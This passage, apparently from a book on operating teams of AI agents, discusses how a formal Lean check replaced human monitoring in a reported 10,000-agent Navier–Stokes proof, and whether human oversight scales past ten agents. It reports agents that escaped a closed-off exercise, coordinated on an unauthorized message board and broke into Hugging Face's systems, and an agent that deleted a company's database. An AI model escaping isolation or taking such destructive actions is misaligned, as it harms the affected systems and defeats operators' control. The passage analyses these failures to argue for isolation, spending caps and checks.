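OpenAI used a far larger team and a much stronger check in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, took 88 hours to prove that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. Producing a version of the proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, took another 17 hours.

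No person followed this work message by message. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, an average of eight to nine a second, and generated about 130 billion tokens. At the same reading speed as before, one person would need about 780 years without a break to read all of it.

Researchers at OpenAI chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model during the run.

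Later, a few people used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them on to other groups. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. This let those few people redirect thousands of agents, but they depended on Codex's selection and might never have learned of a promising idea it overlooked.

The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, which let them look things up without giving them live websites to change or attack. OpenAI says it used the same "monitoring and isolation" as in its other tests of frontier models, but gives no details of what the monitors looked for or found. Its account is therefore much better evidence about the proof than about how the agents behaved.

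### How far a check replaces watching

A small program checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first. Scientific American writes that this check all but guarantees that the proof is correct, and Quanta Magazine reports that it gives mathematicians confidence in the result. Nobody has to read the 2.7 million messages to confirm that the theorem is correct.

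People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove. If its definitions had accidentally allowed an infinite outside force, a correct proof could have established only a trivial result, because an infinite force can produce infinite speed. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the official problem, which is much less work than reading the proof.

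A correct proof also doesn't show what else happened during the run, such as whether some of the agents broke into a university's computers. It doesn't show whether the result was worth the cost either, which OpenAI's executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The operator needs isolation and spending caps for those problems even when the final check is perfect.

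In its article *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, the company noze points out that the Navier-Stokes result can be checked without trusting whoever produced it, but that not all science is mathematics. Most of the work an operator gives to agents is even less like mathematics than other sciences are.

| Work | Available check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | A program checks every step | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
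| A compiler | Test suites and comparison with an established compiler | Untested programs, security and the quality of the code |
| A search for new enzymes | Laboratory experiments, which take much longer than the search | Which candidates to test, and what the results mean |
| A business strategy | Results months later, mixed with other causes | Nearly everything, before the results are in |
| An apology to customers | Software can check the names and the number of recipients | Whether the wording is true, wise and legally safe |

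An operator can check agents' work instead of watching them only if the work can wait until the check is done. A proof does no harm while it waits to be checked, and an agent's code can stay in its container until the tests have run, but an email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it. For work like email, the operator can have several agents research and draft in isolation, and release nothing until it has passed the available checks and a person has read it.

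### Is ten agents the limit?

Tom Davenport, a management scholar and co-author of a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need a human in the loop, and that this works only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten." He thinks larger teams are beyond human control because no person or group of people could keep track of what all the agents are doing. He wants large swarms of agents outlawed.

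The number is an estimate unsupported by measurement. It is reasonable for an operator who means to follow each agent, though even ten is high for some work. In the earlier queueing example, one person could keep at most four agents busy on average, and most of the developers interviewed at Microsoft ran two to four sessions at once.

Davenport's best evidence is the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, in which the limits failed. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately in a closed-off exercise. By Davenport's account, they found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who argues that isolation makes large teams safe has to explain why it would hold next time when it failed here.

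Keeping every agent inside its workspace gets harder as the number of agents grows. If each agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is 0.1% with ten agents and 63% with 10,000. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can tell the rest.

The reply to Davenport is that an operator can control what the team can do and which results to accept without keeping track of every agent. Carlini's 16 agents exceeded Davenport's limit, and they produced a working compiler without anyone watching each step. OpenAI had a thousand times as many agents as Davenport would allow, and it had a reliable way to check their output. Passi and Singh (2026) also argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than humans in the loop, though not to defend large teams.

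The operators of these runs had advantages that most operators lack. They were experts at the companies that made the models, they could discard failed work, and they had time to put the compiler and the proof through much stronger checks than any that exist for a sales plan. The runs are also successes that the companies chose to publish. They show that a very large team can produce a result people can trust, but not how often such a team does harm while working.

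A team of agents small enough for someone to follow can still be dangerous. A single agent deleted PocketOS's database while its owner sat at the computer. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. An operator with three agents and an unrestricted payment key may be in more danger than one with a hundred agents in sealed containers.

Davenport's limit therefore makes most sense for agents that can act on the outside world in ways no program can check. The web shop could let 50 agents compare suppliers and draft product pages in isolation, within a fixed budget, and give only two the keys for refunds and customer email. The operator would still have to sample the drafts for errors, but could read every email from those two agents before it was sent.
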